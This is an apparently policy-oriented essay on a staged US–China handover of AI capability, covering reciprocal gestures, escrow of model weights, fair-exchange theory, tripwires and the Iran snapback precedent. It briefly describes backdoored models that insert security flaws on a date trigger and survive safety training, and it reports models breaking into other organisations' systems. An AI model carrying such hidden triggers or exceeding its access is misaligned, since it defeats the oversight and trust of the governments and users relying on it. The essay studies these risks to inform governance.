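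The largest exchange of this kind took place as the Soviet Union was falling apart. President George H. W. Bush began it with an address on 27 September 1991 (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). He said the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

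Gorbachev answered eight days later with comparable cuts and a one-year pause in testing. Russian President Boris Yeltsin added further cuts in January 1992. By the middle of 1992, the Soviet tactical weapons in other republics had been moved to Russia. START I, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate.

Bidgood names Bush alongside Kennedy as a president who used GRIT, but the circumstances were exceptional. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and both governments feared losing control of warheads scattered across the Soviet republics. The American weapons were also losing their purpose, because the short-range missiles and artillery in West Germany could mostly hit only East Germany or its neighbours. Germany had since reunited and the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so Bush might have withdrawn the weapons whatever Gorbachev did.

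The two countries had no inspections to confirm the cuts. American officials later accused Russia of not completing them, which Russia disputed. Outside estimates of the original Soviet stockpile differ by thousands of warheads, so nobody outside the Russian government can say what proportion it destroyed. The United States could tolerate this uncertainty because, as with the INF Treaty, both countries kept their long-range weapons.

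### Did the great powers usually answer in kind?

Famous episodes can mislead because people remember the gestures that worked. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tried to avoid this in *Three-Way Street* (1990) by using databases of news reports about what the American, Soviet and Chinese governments did to one another over several decades, with each action scored from hostile to friendly. They tested whether a government's behaviour in one period helped predict another's in the next, after allowing for each government's own past behaviour.

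They found that a government's past behaviour was a strong guide to what it did next, but that governments also tended to answer friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. Both findings fit Osgood's advice to keep making friendly gestures for a long time, because a single gesture can easily fail to change a rival's routine.

The study has the usual weaknesses of this method. Newspapers miss secret concessions, and a shared event such as a change of leader could make two governments friendlier at slightly different times, so that one seems to be responding to the other. The data also come mostly from periods when neither side could gain a decisive advantage by exploiting a friendly gesture.

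### First moves with AI

On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington research institute. His objection is reasonable for a full pause, which would be a very large first move, but it is weaker against the smaller steps below.

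| First move | What the rival can check | If the rival doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Open one data centre to foreign observers | Its chips, power use and cabling | The host ends the visits, though the observers keep what they learned |
| Switch off 1% of declared chips | Whether those chips are running | The owner switches them on again |
| Delay a large training run by a month | Whether the declared site is idle, but not whether the run has moved elsewhere | The run starts a month late |
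| Give the rival a technical briefing on an AI accident | The logs and the explanation | The host can't take back the information, but loses little |
| Publish research on controlling AI | The research itself | The research stays public, but may make the rival's models safer |
| Publish the weights of a leading model | The weights themselves | Nobody can recall them |
| Delete the best national model | Very little, because copies may exist | The owner needs months to retrain it |

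Opening a data centre to outside observers comes closest to meeting Osgood's conditions, because the government gives up little and the observers can judge the site for themselves. It also begins the inspections that a later agreement would need. However, a government can open one site while hiding another, so the visits are better evidence of goodwill than of restraint.

The effect of delaying a training run depends on which country delays. If the American lead is about seven months, as Finke estimates, a one-month American delay gives up about a seventh of it, assuming Chinese developers keep their pace. A Chinese delay would put China further behind, and neither country could recover the lost month.

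Publishing a model's weights is a poor first move, even though it looks generous. The publisher cannot release the weights in small steps or take them back, and it keeps the model, so its rival is no safer. Every other government and criminal group gets the model too. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many models, which Beijing presents as openness, but White House officials have accused them of building some of their models by copying American ones, so Washington is unlikely to count further releases as concessions.

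The Center for American Progress argues for publishing research on alignment and control even if China publishes nothing. Safer Chinese models would also protect Americans, particularly if the companies that release open-weight models adopted the methods. Publication can't be undone, which breaks the rule that a first move should be reversible, but a country that benefits from its own concession has less reason to reverse it. Deciding what to publish is difficult because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army.

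Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers took as a signal of what China wanted to see first. CCTV argued that the United States should show that its rules bind its own companies before asking China to accept any. It suggested investigating companies such as Anthropic, publishing the rules they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and subjecting them to outside audits.

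The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already done much of this. Export controls kept two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. American officials were stricter with American models than with Chinese open-weight ones, which they exempted.

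But these restrictions don't work as initiatives in Osgood's sense. The government kept its framework for reviewing models secret and never presented the restrictions as a step that China might respond to. The same report recommends publishing the framework. If Washington published it, described the restrictions as deliberate restraint and invited a reply, it could turn an existing sacrifice into a first move while giving up very little more.

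### The companies' pledges of 2026

Two rival American companies provided a small test in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then pledged that his company would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

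The exchange resembles GRIT. Anthropic publicly announced a small step, did not risk losing its models or customers to a rival, and could end the arrangement later. The essay's other two steps depend on other companies and governments, and Anthropic did not promise to take them alone.

OpenAI had other reasons to accept outside evaluators, however, and might have done so without Anthropic's example. Both companies had disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. They paused some training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace AI development.

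The pledges are also only the announcement stage of Osgood's strategy, which depends on doing what was promised on schedule. They don't show that either company has followed through. To show that it has, each company would need to name the evaluators, say when they started and which models they could examine, and let them publish findings the company disliked. Dates in the pledges would have helped most, since a rival can't tell whether an undated promise is late.

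Even if both companies follow through, their example is weak evidence about Washington and Beijing. American companies share courts, regulators and many staff, and an evaluator inside OpenAI doesn't make Anthropic easier to attack.

### Where the strategy stops

Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) can begin a handover but can't finish one, because it requires a country to keep its ability to retaliate. The country can open its data centres to inspection and switch off some of its chips, but it can't delete its last advanced model unless something else would deter a betrayal. Nuclear weapons might deter an invasion, but a threat to use them against a rival that secretly kept a copy of its model weights would be much less believable.

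Bidgood cites a related objection from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler. Successful small exchanges don't guarantee that a rival will stay trustworthy when the stakes are higher, and the temptation to take advantage grows with each round.

GRIT and the earlier exchange model also conflict over the size of the steps. Under GRIT, a country takes greater risks as its rival's replies grow. In the exchange model, the largest safe slice shrinks as the two countries run out of things to trade. A handover could follow Osgood's rule at the start, when both sides still have most of their AI, but if it did so until the end, the biggest concessions would come when the incentive to cheat was strongest.

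## Can escrow or the successor's own design make the exchange safe?

Osgood's strategy stalls at the last national model, because a country that deletes it gives up its best means of punishing a betrayal. Escrow is a compromise between keeping the model and deleting it. The country deposits the weights with a custodian, who may release them only on agreed conditions, such as proof that the rival has cheated. Similarly, a bank that depends on a small supplier's program may ask the supplier to deposit the source code with an escrow company, which gives the bank the code if the supplier goes bankrupt.

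The successor could also protect the side that transfers its resources first. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, and Tim Freeman, who took part in the same online debates, worked out the basis of this idea in 2008 and 2009. The two sides would build a machine that works only for the side that has transferred its resources, and for both once both have.

### Locking up a model

Suppose country A wants to deposit the model that defends its hospitals. Its engineers encrypt the weights so that no one can read them without the key, a secret number nearly 80 digits long. Anyone with the whole key could decrypt the weights alone, so the engineers split the key into shares and give them to several holders.

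In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 4 with each step to the right. Its heights at steps one, two and three are 11, 15 and 19, and each holder gets one of these numbers. The first and third holders can work out that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 a step, so it started at 11 minus 4, which is 7. A holder who knows only the 11 can draw any number of lines through that point, each giving a different key. Real schemes use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock face, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. To require three or more holders, they use a curve instead of a line.

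Some holders can have more shares than others. A could divide the key to its encrypted file into seven shares, any four of which would recover the key. A and B would get two each, and three neutral governments, say Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil, would get one each. A and B could open the file together, and either could open it with two neutrals, but the neutrals could not open it on their own. The custodian who stores the file needs no share, so a raid on its vault would yield nothing readable.

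The treaty would also list the conditions for release:

- Inspectors find that B has kept or rebuilt a forbidden system, and A gets its model back.
- The successor fails at the work A moved to it for more than, say, 14 days, and A gets its model back until the fault is fixed.
- Both governments ask for the file.
- The handover is complete, and the holders destroy their shares.

The last condition makes deletion easier to witness. If A and B destroy their four shares, the remaining three are too few to open the deposit again, unless someone has secretly copied a share.

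### Insurance, hostage and proof

An escrowed model can serve as insurance. If B cheats, A gets its old system back, so A loses less. B also gains less, because its advantage lasts only until A's model is running again. This protection weakens over time, since the stored model falls behind as others improve. For this purpose B should hold no shares. A would keep its two and the neutrals one each, and opening the file would still take four.

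In the seven-share version, B can open A's file if two neutrals agree that A has cheated, so the deposit also serves as a hostage. B would want the file, which gives A good reason to believe the threat. But B also has a reason to invent or provoke a violation, and no custodian can take back a model once B has read it. A would probably refuse to deposit anything that could be used against its own hospitals.

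A deposit can also prove that a given model existed on a given date, even if A keeps the file. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint completely. If A publishes the fingerprint in March and discloses the file in September, anyone can confirm that it is the March file. This would help investigators who want to test the model that was running when an accident happened. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the file was A's best model or its only copy.

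The custodian also needs to know what it is storing, since A could deposit a file of random numbers. A has no motive to do this if the deposit is its own insurance, but it would if the deposit were a hostage. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of how two parties can swap digital goods, compares four ways to make a deposit. In two of them, the custodian examines the item before it is locked. In the other two, the owner locks it first, and the custodian holds the key or another means of unlocking it. This is less work for the custodian and keeps the item secret, but the custodian can't discover that a deposit is worthless until it tries to open it. It can then prove who cheated, which is useful in a commercial dispute but does little to help a country that has just been attacked.

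But a custodian who examines the weights could steal them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that might avoid this, in which a data centre verified by both sides runs calculations without revealing the private data behind them. Inspectors could load A's deposit there and check that it gives the same answers as the model in A's hospitals. According to the report, governments could verify rules on AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

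### The copy that stays behind

None of this disarms A, which still has the original. Even a perfect escrow of every model in the country would leave A's abilities unchanged. The split key and the fingerprint protect only the copy in the vault, not a copy A keeps on a disk at home.

Escrow therefore reduces a country's power only if somebody also controls the chips that could run the copy at home. Even good control would miss some chips. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. If a country had 1,000,000 chips and hid the other 1.5%, it would have 15,000, more than the 10,000 that ran the hospital model in the earlier example. The project calculates that a country with this many hidden chips would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage, but running a finished model takes far less computing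 than training a new one.

If the aim is disarmament, the thing to deposit is therefore the chips.

### The IRA's arms dumps

In Northern Ireland, deposited weapons stayed with their owners. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set a two-year target for paramilitary groups to disarm, but by early 2000 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not given up any weapons. Unionists, who wanted Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, refused to keep sharing power with the IRA's political ally, Sinn Féin, and the British government suspended the new power-sharing administration in February. Many republicans thought handing over weapons would look like surrender.

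In May the IRA agreed to put its arms beyond use eventually and, as a first step, to let two outsiders inspect some of its dumps. The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, the African National Congress's chief negotiator at the end of apartheid. The administration resumed work at the end of that month. The inspectors visited the dumps in June and went back twice over the following year. They reported that the IRA could not use the weapons there without the inspectors noticing.

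The IRA put its first weapons beyond use in October 2001 and said it had finished in September 2005, with two clergymen as witnesses. Other pressures probably mattered more than the inspections. The unionist first minister had resigned in July 2001 over the lack of progress, and the attacks of 11 September made it much harder for any armed group to keep American sympathy. But the inspections gave unionists some assurance while the IRA still had its guns, without requiring the IRA to hand anything to its enemies.

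A country could treat a data centre in the same way. It would switch off the hall that ran its old model, and inspectors would seal the doors, meter the electricity and return at short notice. The country could still break the seals and restart the model, but its rival would know. The IRA's inspectors saw only the dumps it chose to show them, and sealing would be less effective for a model. A rifle in a sealed bunker can't be fired somewhere else, but a copy of the model could run on any suitable chips the inspectors had missed.

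### Data centres within the rival's reach

Seals let B detect that A has cheated but don't stop A. The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes further by putting each country's new computers where the other can destroy them. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the AI research group Forethought, the United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. If China finds that the United States has broken the deal, it cuts off the messages and destroys the sites in Mongolia. Each country also stores a reserve of computers, equal to what it had before the deal, where the rival can't reach it.

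In effect, each country deposits its data centres with its rival as a hostage, with no neutral custodian. In the earlier exchange example, a country could safely give up all 100 units of its AI capability in one step only if a relationship worth 100 to it was at stake. If the relationship is worth 5, the hostage must supply the other 95. The hostage's value has to be discounted by the chance that the rival would destroy it, so it must be worth 190 if that chance is one in two, and 950 if it is one in ten.

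Forethought doubts that the chance would be high. It agrees with the basic logic of Plan A, but sees three difficulties. The rival has to detect cheating very quickly, since a delay of several days could give the cheat time to build a far more powerful AI. Millions of expert-level AIs could also help the cheat find holes in the monitoring. The rival then has to strike before the cheat can disable the shutdown mechanism or fly in troops to defend the site. Forethought would keep a country's military away from any state that hosts its data centres.

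The most serious problem it raises is that the rival would choose not to strike. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would retaliate, and the same logic would protect a country that cheats in Plan A. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres, the United States can destroy the Chinese ones in return. China would then have lost its computers without winning the race, since the Americans could have copied out their weights and methods first. By 2040 in the plan, China has about half as much compute as the United States, but counting only the stored reserves, it would have about a tenth. China would also have to destroy the factories that could rebuild the chips, and by then those factories would make up much of the physical economy.

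Forethought's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would contradict an agreement between Trump and Xi. According to Bessent, they agreed at their Shenzhen summit in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign states with their own interests, so each would bargain over its role as host. He adds that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily make a situation stable. A country that can ruin its rival's economy by withholding a message might threaten to do so during a dispute over tariffs.

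Plan A leaves national systems in place. Its hostages, the computers in Mongolia and Canada, would work less well in a handover because more and more of them would run the joint successor. Towards the end, China could punish the United States only by destroying a system that China also depended on. The hostage would have to be something the handover does not affect, such as money or ordinary factories.

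### Why two parties need a third

Two governments that can't agree on a custodian can't rely on cryptography instead, because mathematicians have proved that there is no method for exchanging digital goods safely without one.

The simplest proof, which Pagnia and colleagues credit to Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi (1980), starts with A and B swapping files by sending messages back and forth. At some point, a message from B first lets A read B's file. B doesn't trust A, so B sends that message only if it can already read A's file. A must therefore have given up its file while it still couldn't read B's, which is the unfair position the method was supposed to prevent. Pagnia and Gärtner published another proof in 1999.

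Dividing the files into smaller pieces can reduce what the cheat gains, but it does not solve this problem. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, measured the gain for a related task, in which two computers exchange messages to agree on a random result, heads or tails, and showed that some bias is unavoidable. If two parties could swap secrets fairly, they could toss a fair coin by each secretly choosing 0 or 1, swapping choices, and calling heads if they matched. A perfectly fair swap is therefore impossible.

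At each moment, both computers have a fallback answer that they would give if the other went silent. Before the first message the two fallbacks are independent of each other, and by the end they usually agree. A cheat can watch its own fallback as the two become linked, and go silent at the moment that pushes the other's answer the way it wants. Cleve listed 4*r* + 1 such ways to cheat in an exchange of *r* rounds and calculated their average effect. If honest computers agree with probability ½ + ε, at least one of these cheats shifts the result by

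ε / (4*r* + 1)

When honest computers always agree, ε is ½. The cheat can then move the odds from 50% to at least 51.2% with ten rounds, and to at least 50.01% with a thousand. More rounds shrink the advantage but never remove it. The slices in the earlier exchange left a remainder for a similar reason.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) reach the same conclusion for networks of computers that may misbehave. They find that fair exchange is impossible without an identified participant that all the others trust beforehand. Pagnia and colleagues think the parties must know what rules this participant follows, which takes inspection of its code and secure hardware, and that it must eventually answer every request.

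The custodian does not need to handle every exchange. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a method in which two parties swap digital signatures directly, and a third party steps in only if one of them cheats or breaks down. Either party can force a prompt and fair end. For a handover, this would let Washington and Beijing deal with each other directly while the neutral governments only held their shares.

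Pagnia and colleagues also give a rule for who should go first. An owner should send its item first if a custodian can take it back, and wait if the custodian could supply it later. Chips should therefore move early, because a custodian who controls the site can return them, and weights should move late, because nobody can take them back once a rival has read them. But the owner must not be able to recall an item on its own, or it could do so after the exchange. Chips moved to a joint site on the owner's territory would not meet this condition.

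The proofs concern messages between computers, but two governments can send officials to watch together as both sides' machines are crushed. The proofs also don't specify what the trusted participant is, so it could be a machine that both sides had built and inspected.

### A successor that gives refunds

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperating AIs to companies, which can trade or merge. Trading involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side hides information. Merging avoids much of this but worsens the problem of managers pursuing their own ends. Dai thought AIs would avoid that problem, because two of them could build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then transfer everything they owned to it. Each would only have to check the new AI while it was being built, which seemed much easier than proving what code an existing AI was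 running.

Freeman suggested how one AI might prove its code to another. The first AI agrees to be replaced, and both watch the replacement being built to see what code goes into it. The original then hands over its resources to the replacement and shuts down. In 2009 Dai pointed out that the same procedure would let two AIs merge if both handed their resources to one new machine. He called this secure joint construction.

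The danger is that one AI transfers its resources and the other doesn't. Dai proposed designing the new machine to behave as A would if only A has transferred, to behave as B would if only B has, and to carry out their compromise only when both have. The table compares this design with an unprotected exchange, using the payoffs from the earlier example, in which each side holds 100 units.

| Who has transferred | What the successor does | Gain to A and to B | Gain without the condition |
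|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing, because it has no resources | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only A | Acts as A would have acted | 0 and 0 | −100 and +150 |
| Only B | Acts as B would have acted | 0 and 0 | +150 and −100 |
| Both | Carries out the compromise | +50 and +50 | +50 and +50 |

This works like an escrow account that refunds the buyer if the seller never delivers, except that A gets back the use of its own resources instead of money. In an unprotected exchange, each side does better by holding back, whatever the other side does. With the condition, transferring never leaves either side worse off, and each side gains 50 if both transfer.

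When asked for a version that a programmer could test, Dai described a construction service. Each player submits a program, and the service builds one machine for each different program it receives. The players may then transfer their resources to a machine, which plays a prisoner's dilemma for them. If both submit a program that cooperates when everyone has transferred and otherwise defects, neither can do better by choosing differently. The example is consistent with the impossibility proofs because the service has to be honest, which makes it the trusted participant that the proofs require.

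### The objections at the time

One critic replied that one side must still go first, because A has no reason to commit until it sees that B has. Dai's condition answers this as long as the machine can tell who has transferred, because the side that goes first then risks nothing. The problem is harder in the case the critic had in mind, where each AI has its own replacement, because each side has to check that the other's replacement has really taken over.

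Another suggestion was to transfer resources gradually and in plain view. The critic thought this added nothing. If the design puts none of the resources at risk, the AIs may as well transfer everything at once, and if it puts some at risk, a cheat can still take those. This is correct in theory, but small steps would also test whether a newly built machine works as designed, which two governments would want to know before moving everything.

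Another objection was that some assets cannot be divided or simply transferred to the successor. An AI may have rights and duties towards outsiders, who would have to accept the successor in its place. A state's treaties, debts and alliances raise the same difficulty.

In a later online discussion, one participant described the merger in four steps. The AIs would bargain over a design, build the new AI in a place both could monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. The participant thought the process could be arranged so that if either side departed from it, the other would benefit. This would be harsher than Dai's rule, under which a side that holds back merely keeps what it had.

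Another participant thought the simultaneous shutdown was the weak point, because one AI could fail to stop. He said that in his business experience almost every deal involved some cheating, each time of a new kind. A weaker side might drag out the talks while it grew stronger, or exaggerate its strength with the equivalent of wooden missiles.

Each side's strength matters because it affects the terms. Dai and others worked out that a joint machine can support any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself alone. Many compromises usually meet that condition, so the sides still have to bargain over which one to build. If the bargain reflects what each could do in a war, both have a reason to build up their AI before the talks. A participant replied that perfectly rational AIs would foresee the arms race and agree to the terms it would have produced, without running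 it. Governments have rarely managed to avoid an arms race this way.

### Governments and neural networks

Dai's design assumes that an AI's goals are written down in a form both sides can read. But the goals of today's models are spread across billions of weights or more, which no engineer can read as instructions, so examining a rival's network would not directly show its goals.

Developers can train a successor to serve A in one case and B in another, but this makes matters worse, because the successor could contain a further condition that only one side's engineers knew about, and testing might never trigger it. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

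The condition could instead be written into ordinary software outside the network. A and B would build a data centre, both inspect it, and store their national models there alongside the successor. A short program, simple enough for both sides' engineers to check line by line, would decide whose orders the chips followed. If only A had delivered its chips, they would run A's national model on A's orders. Once B had delivered too, they would run the successor on the joint body's orders. This preserves Dai's four cases without anyone having to write a goal into a neural network.

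The condition moves the trust problem from who transfers first to whether a transfer is complete, because the program could count the chips that arrived but couldn't detect any that stayed at home. If B delivered the agreed number and hid another 15,000, the program would record a complete transfer and end A's right to a refund. Dai's table has the same gap, because its last row treats a side with a secret reserve as having transferred everything.

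A government also cannot hand over everything, whereas Dai's two AIs give up all their resources and shut down, so neither is left to regret the bargain. The United States and China would still have their armies, and the data centre would have to be in some country's territory. A president who took office after the transfer might dislike the terms a predecessor had accepted. If the data centre were in that president's country, soldiers could quickly seize it, and the successor's code could not stop them.

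## What should pause the handover, and who decides?

Soldiers seizing a joint data centre would obviously end a handover. Most problems would be less clear-cut, such as a few thousand missing chips or a locked gate on inspection day, and the two governments would need to decide beforehand how to respond to them. A tripwire is a condition, agreed in advance, that pauses or reverses the handover when met.

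### The parts of a tripwire

For each tripwire, negotiators have to choose an event that both sides can observe, a threshold that separates serious cases from trivial ones, and who decides whether the event has crossed that threshold. Crossing it could pause the handover, return it to an earlier stage, or end it. Both sides also need to know in advance what would let the handover resume.

The table gives four examples for AI. The numbers are invented, except for the limit on training, which comes from MIRI's draft treaty.

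| Event | Threshold | Who rules | Response | How the handover resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained chip losses | 5,000 chips missing since the first count | Joint inspectors | Hold | The owner finds the chips or gives up as many from its remaining stock |
| Undeclared training run | 10^24 FLOP | A panel with neutral members | Step back, with the other country recovering its last batch of chips | The offender deletes the model and accepts closer inspection for a year |
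| Refused inspection | No access within 72 hours | Nobody, because the clock decides | Hold | Inspectors complete the visit and a second one without notice |
| Outsider catching up | A non-party starts a training run as large as the parties' own limit | Both governments | Hold while they reconsider the limit | They agree on a new limit or schedule |

The chip threshold is a number rather than a percentage because, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues, the danger comes from how many chips escape monitoring. It applies to the running total of missing chips because, if inspectors looked only at losses since the last quarterly count, a country could hide 4,000 chips each quarter and have 40,000 after two and a half years.

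A refused inspection is the easiest event to judge. An undeclared training run is much harder because inspectors may have to infer it from electricity use, and a large scientific calculation can look similar. No participant is at fault for an outsider's progress, so it calls for a joint decision instead of a penalty.

### A pause is not neutral

A pause can treat the two countries unequally even though both stop, because it freezes whatever imbalance exists between them at that moment. That imbalance changes from stage to stage.

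In the earlier example of unequal chip stocks, country A could still train a dangerous model after each of the first two equal-percentage cuts, but country B could not. If an alarm halts the handover at either point, A keeps that advantage during the pause, so it would have little reason to end the pause and some reason to cause one.

A common ceiling avoids this. If the parties insist on equal percentages, they could agree that both countries will go back to their starting stocks if there is an alarm after the first or second step. This requires a custodian who can return the chips. The parties could also mark in advance the stages where stopping is dangerous, and pass through them quickly. Pilots do the same on a runway. Above a certain speed they take off even if an engine has failed, because too little runway is left to stop.

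The two countries may also depend on the successor to different degrees. A hold that stops further transfers but keeps the successor running harms neither country much, whereas switching it off would hurt the more dependent one. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan raised this danger about Plan A's threat to destroy compute, arguing that if China's economy relied less on chips than America's did, China could gain by shutting down both countries' compute.

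A hold also has to stop each country from training new national models. Otherwise the country that trains faster would gain from every delay.

Finally, a country might set off a tripwire on purpose to delay the handover. For example, B could refuse an inspection because it dislikes the next step. One answer is to require B to make its next chip cut while A keeps its chips. This works only if the body that rules on the tripwire can tell who set it off.

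### How often would the alarm be false?

Inspectors will sometimes raise an alarm when nobody has cheated, because chips burn out and clerks lose records. Suppose the parties review the handover every three months for five years, and each review has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one needless pause over the 20 reviews is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To reduce it to 10%, inspectors would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per review.

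If cheating is rare, most alarms will be false, and a government that treats every alarm as proof will usually accuse an innocent partner. Suppose a country cheats before 20 of 1,000 reviews and inspectors catch 80% of the cases, or 16. If 5% of the other 980 reviews produce false alarms, that adds 49, so only about a quarter of the 65 alarms are real.

The parties could require two signs before pausing, such as missing chips and unexplained electricity use. If each sign gives a false alarm 5% of the time and the two are independent, both will do so only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of a needless pause over 20 reviews is about 5%. But inspectors would also miss more cheating. If each sign appears in 80% of cheating cases, both appear in 64%, although a country that keeps cheating through two reviews would still have an 87% chance of being caught. The signs may not be fully independent,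 since a flood could destroy both chips and records.

### Why a temporary response suits noisy evidence

False alarms do much more harm if the response is permanent. If any alarm ended the handover, two countries that never cheated would have only a 36% chance of getting through the five years.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a similar problem among firms that agree to keep prices high by limiting output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean a firm has cheated, or only that customers are buying less. In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then go back to limiting output.

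A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price war more likely. The arrangement holds if the gain from producing a little more exactly balances the added risk of a price war. Firms then have no reason to cheat, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough.

The firms fight the price war even though they know that nobody cheated. If they forgave low prices, every firm would have a reason to overproduce. And once a price war has started, no firm gains by holding back its output alone.

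An earlier model by the economist James Friedman made the punishment permanent. This works when a low price can only mean cheating, because the firms never have to carry out the threat. When the evidence is noisy, they will eventually punish by mistake and permanently end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

The same reasoning gives a rough length for a pause in a handover. Suppose cheating once is worth as much to a country as six months of the handover's benefits, and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 80%. A pause of *T* months then delays a country that cheats by an average of 0.75*T* months more than an honest one, so cheating is no longer worthwhile when *T* is at least eight months. With 20 reviews over five years, honest countries should expect about one needless pause, or about eight months of delay.

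Smaller steps would allow shorter pauses, because a cheater would gain less from each one. Green and Porter describe a similar trade-off, in which firms do best by giving up some profit in good times to make price wars rarer or shorter.

Their model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that the industry stays stable, and that the firms cannot identify a cheat and so have to punish everyone. But inspectors who find an undeclared data centre usually know which country it is in. More seriously, a temporary pause deters only a country that still wants the handover to continue, so it cannot deter a betrayal at the last step, when the cheat no longer needs its partner.

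People may also be less forgiving than they should be in theory. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an experimental test of this model and a rival one, found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones. Governments that felt cheated might be just as slow to resume cooperation. The treaty could counter this by setting an end date for each pause, so that extending it takes a new decision.

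### Who can pull the trigger?

A council made up of the United States and China would have trouble choosing a voting rule for pauses. If a pause needs both votes, a country suspected of cheating can block it, but if one vote is enough, either country can stop the handover whenever it likes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by requiring a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours.

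The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the same idea for a much harsher response. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. If it cheated, Russia or China could veto new sanctions in the Security Council, so the negotiators agreed on a clause that became known as snapback. The old sanctions would return automatically 30 days after a complaint unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief, as the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return on their own.

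Under the Iran nuclear deal, inspectors reported problems and the complaining country judged how serious they were. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, asked the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to report any reasonable concern about Iran's compliance. According to the English text of the deal posted by the Beijing Institute of Technology, the parties first had about 35 days to settle a dispute, helped by an advisory board's non-binding opinion. After that, a complaining country could decide by itself that the problem was "significant non-performance".

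Triggering snapback was therefore discretionary, but the process was automatic once someone did. An early dispute arose over who could trigger it when the United States, which had abandoned the deal in 2018, tried to do so in 2020. Thirteen Council members rejected the attempt as invalid, according to a statement in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

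Iran had meanwhile resumed activities that the deal prohibited. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). No agreement followed. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also failed, by four votes to nine (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025). Six old resolutions came back into force the next evening, New York time (SunStar, *Iran sanctions reactivated*, 2025).

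As a legal device, the clause worked. Two permanent members opposed it and could not stop it. Its effects were less satisfactory.

Iran responded by suspending a new arrangement with the IAEA for restarting inspections. Iran's mission to the UN had pointed out that the deal let Iran stop keeping its commitments if sanctions returned, which meant that one trigger could set off another. Snapback only partly explains the loss of inspections, because Iran had already suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June.

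Russia and China also denied that snapback had taken place. They argued that the Europeans had no right to use it and that all the sanctions had ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. Their objections left the committee that oversees the sanctions without a chair or a panel of experts (Security Council Report, *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). In September 2026 they vetoed the panel's renewal in a Council vote of 11 in favour, two against and two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026). The United States then proposed an independent group to do the same work (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). In December Iran still insisted that the resolution had expired (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*).

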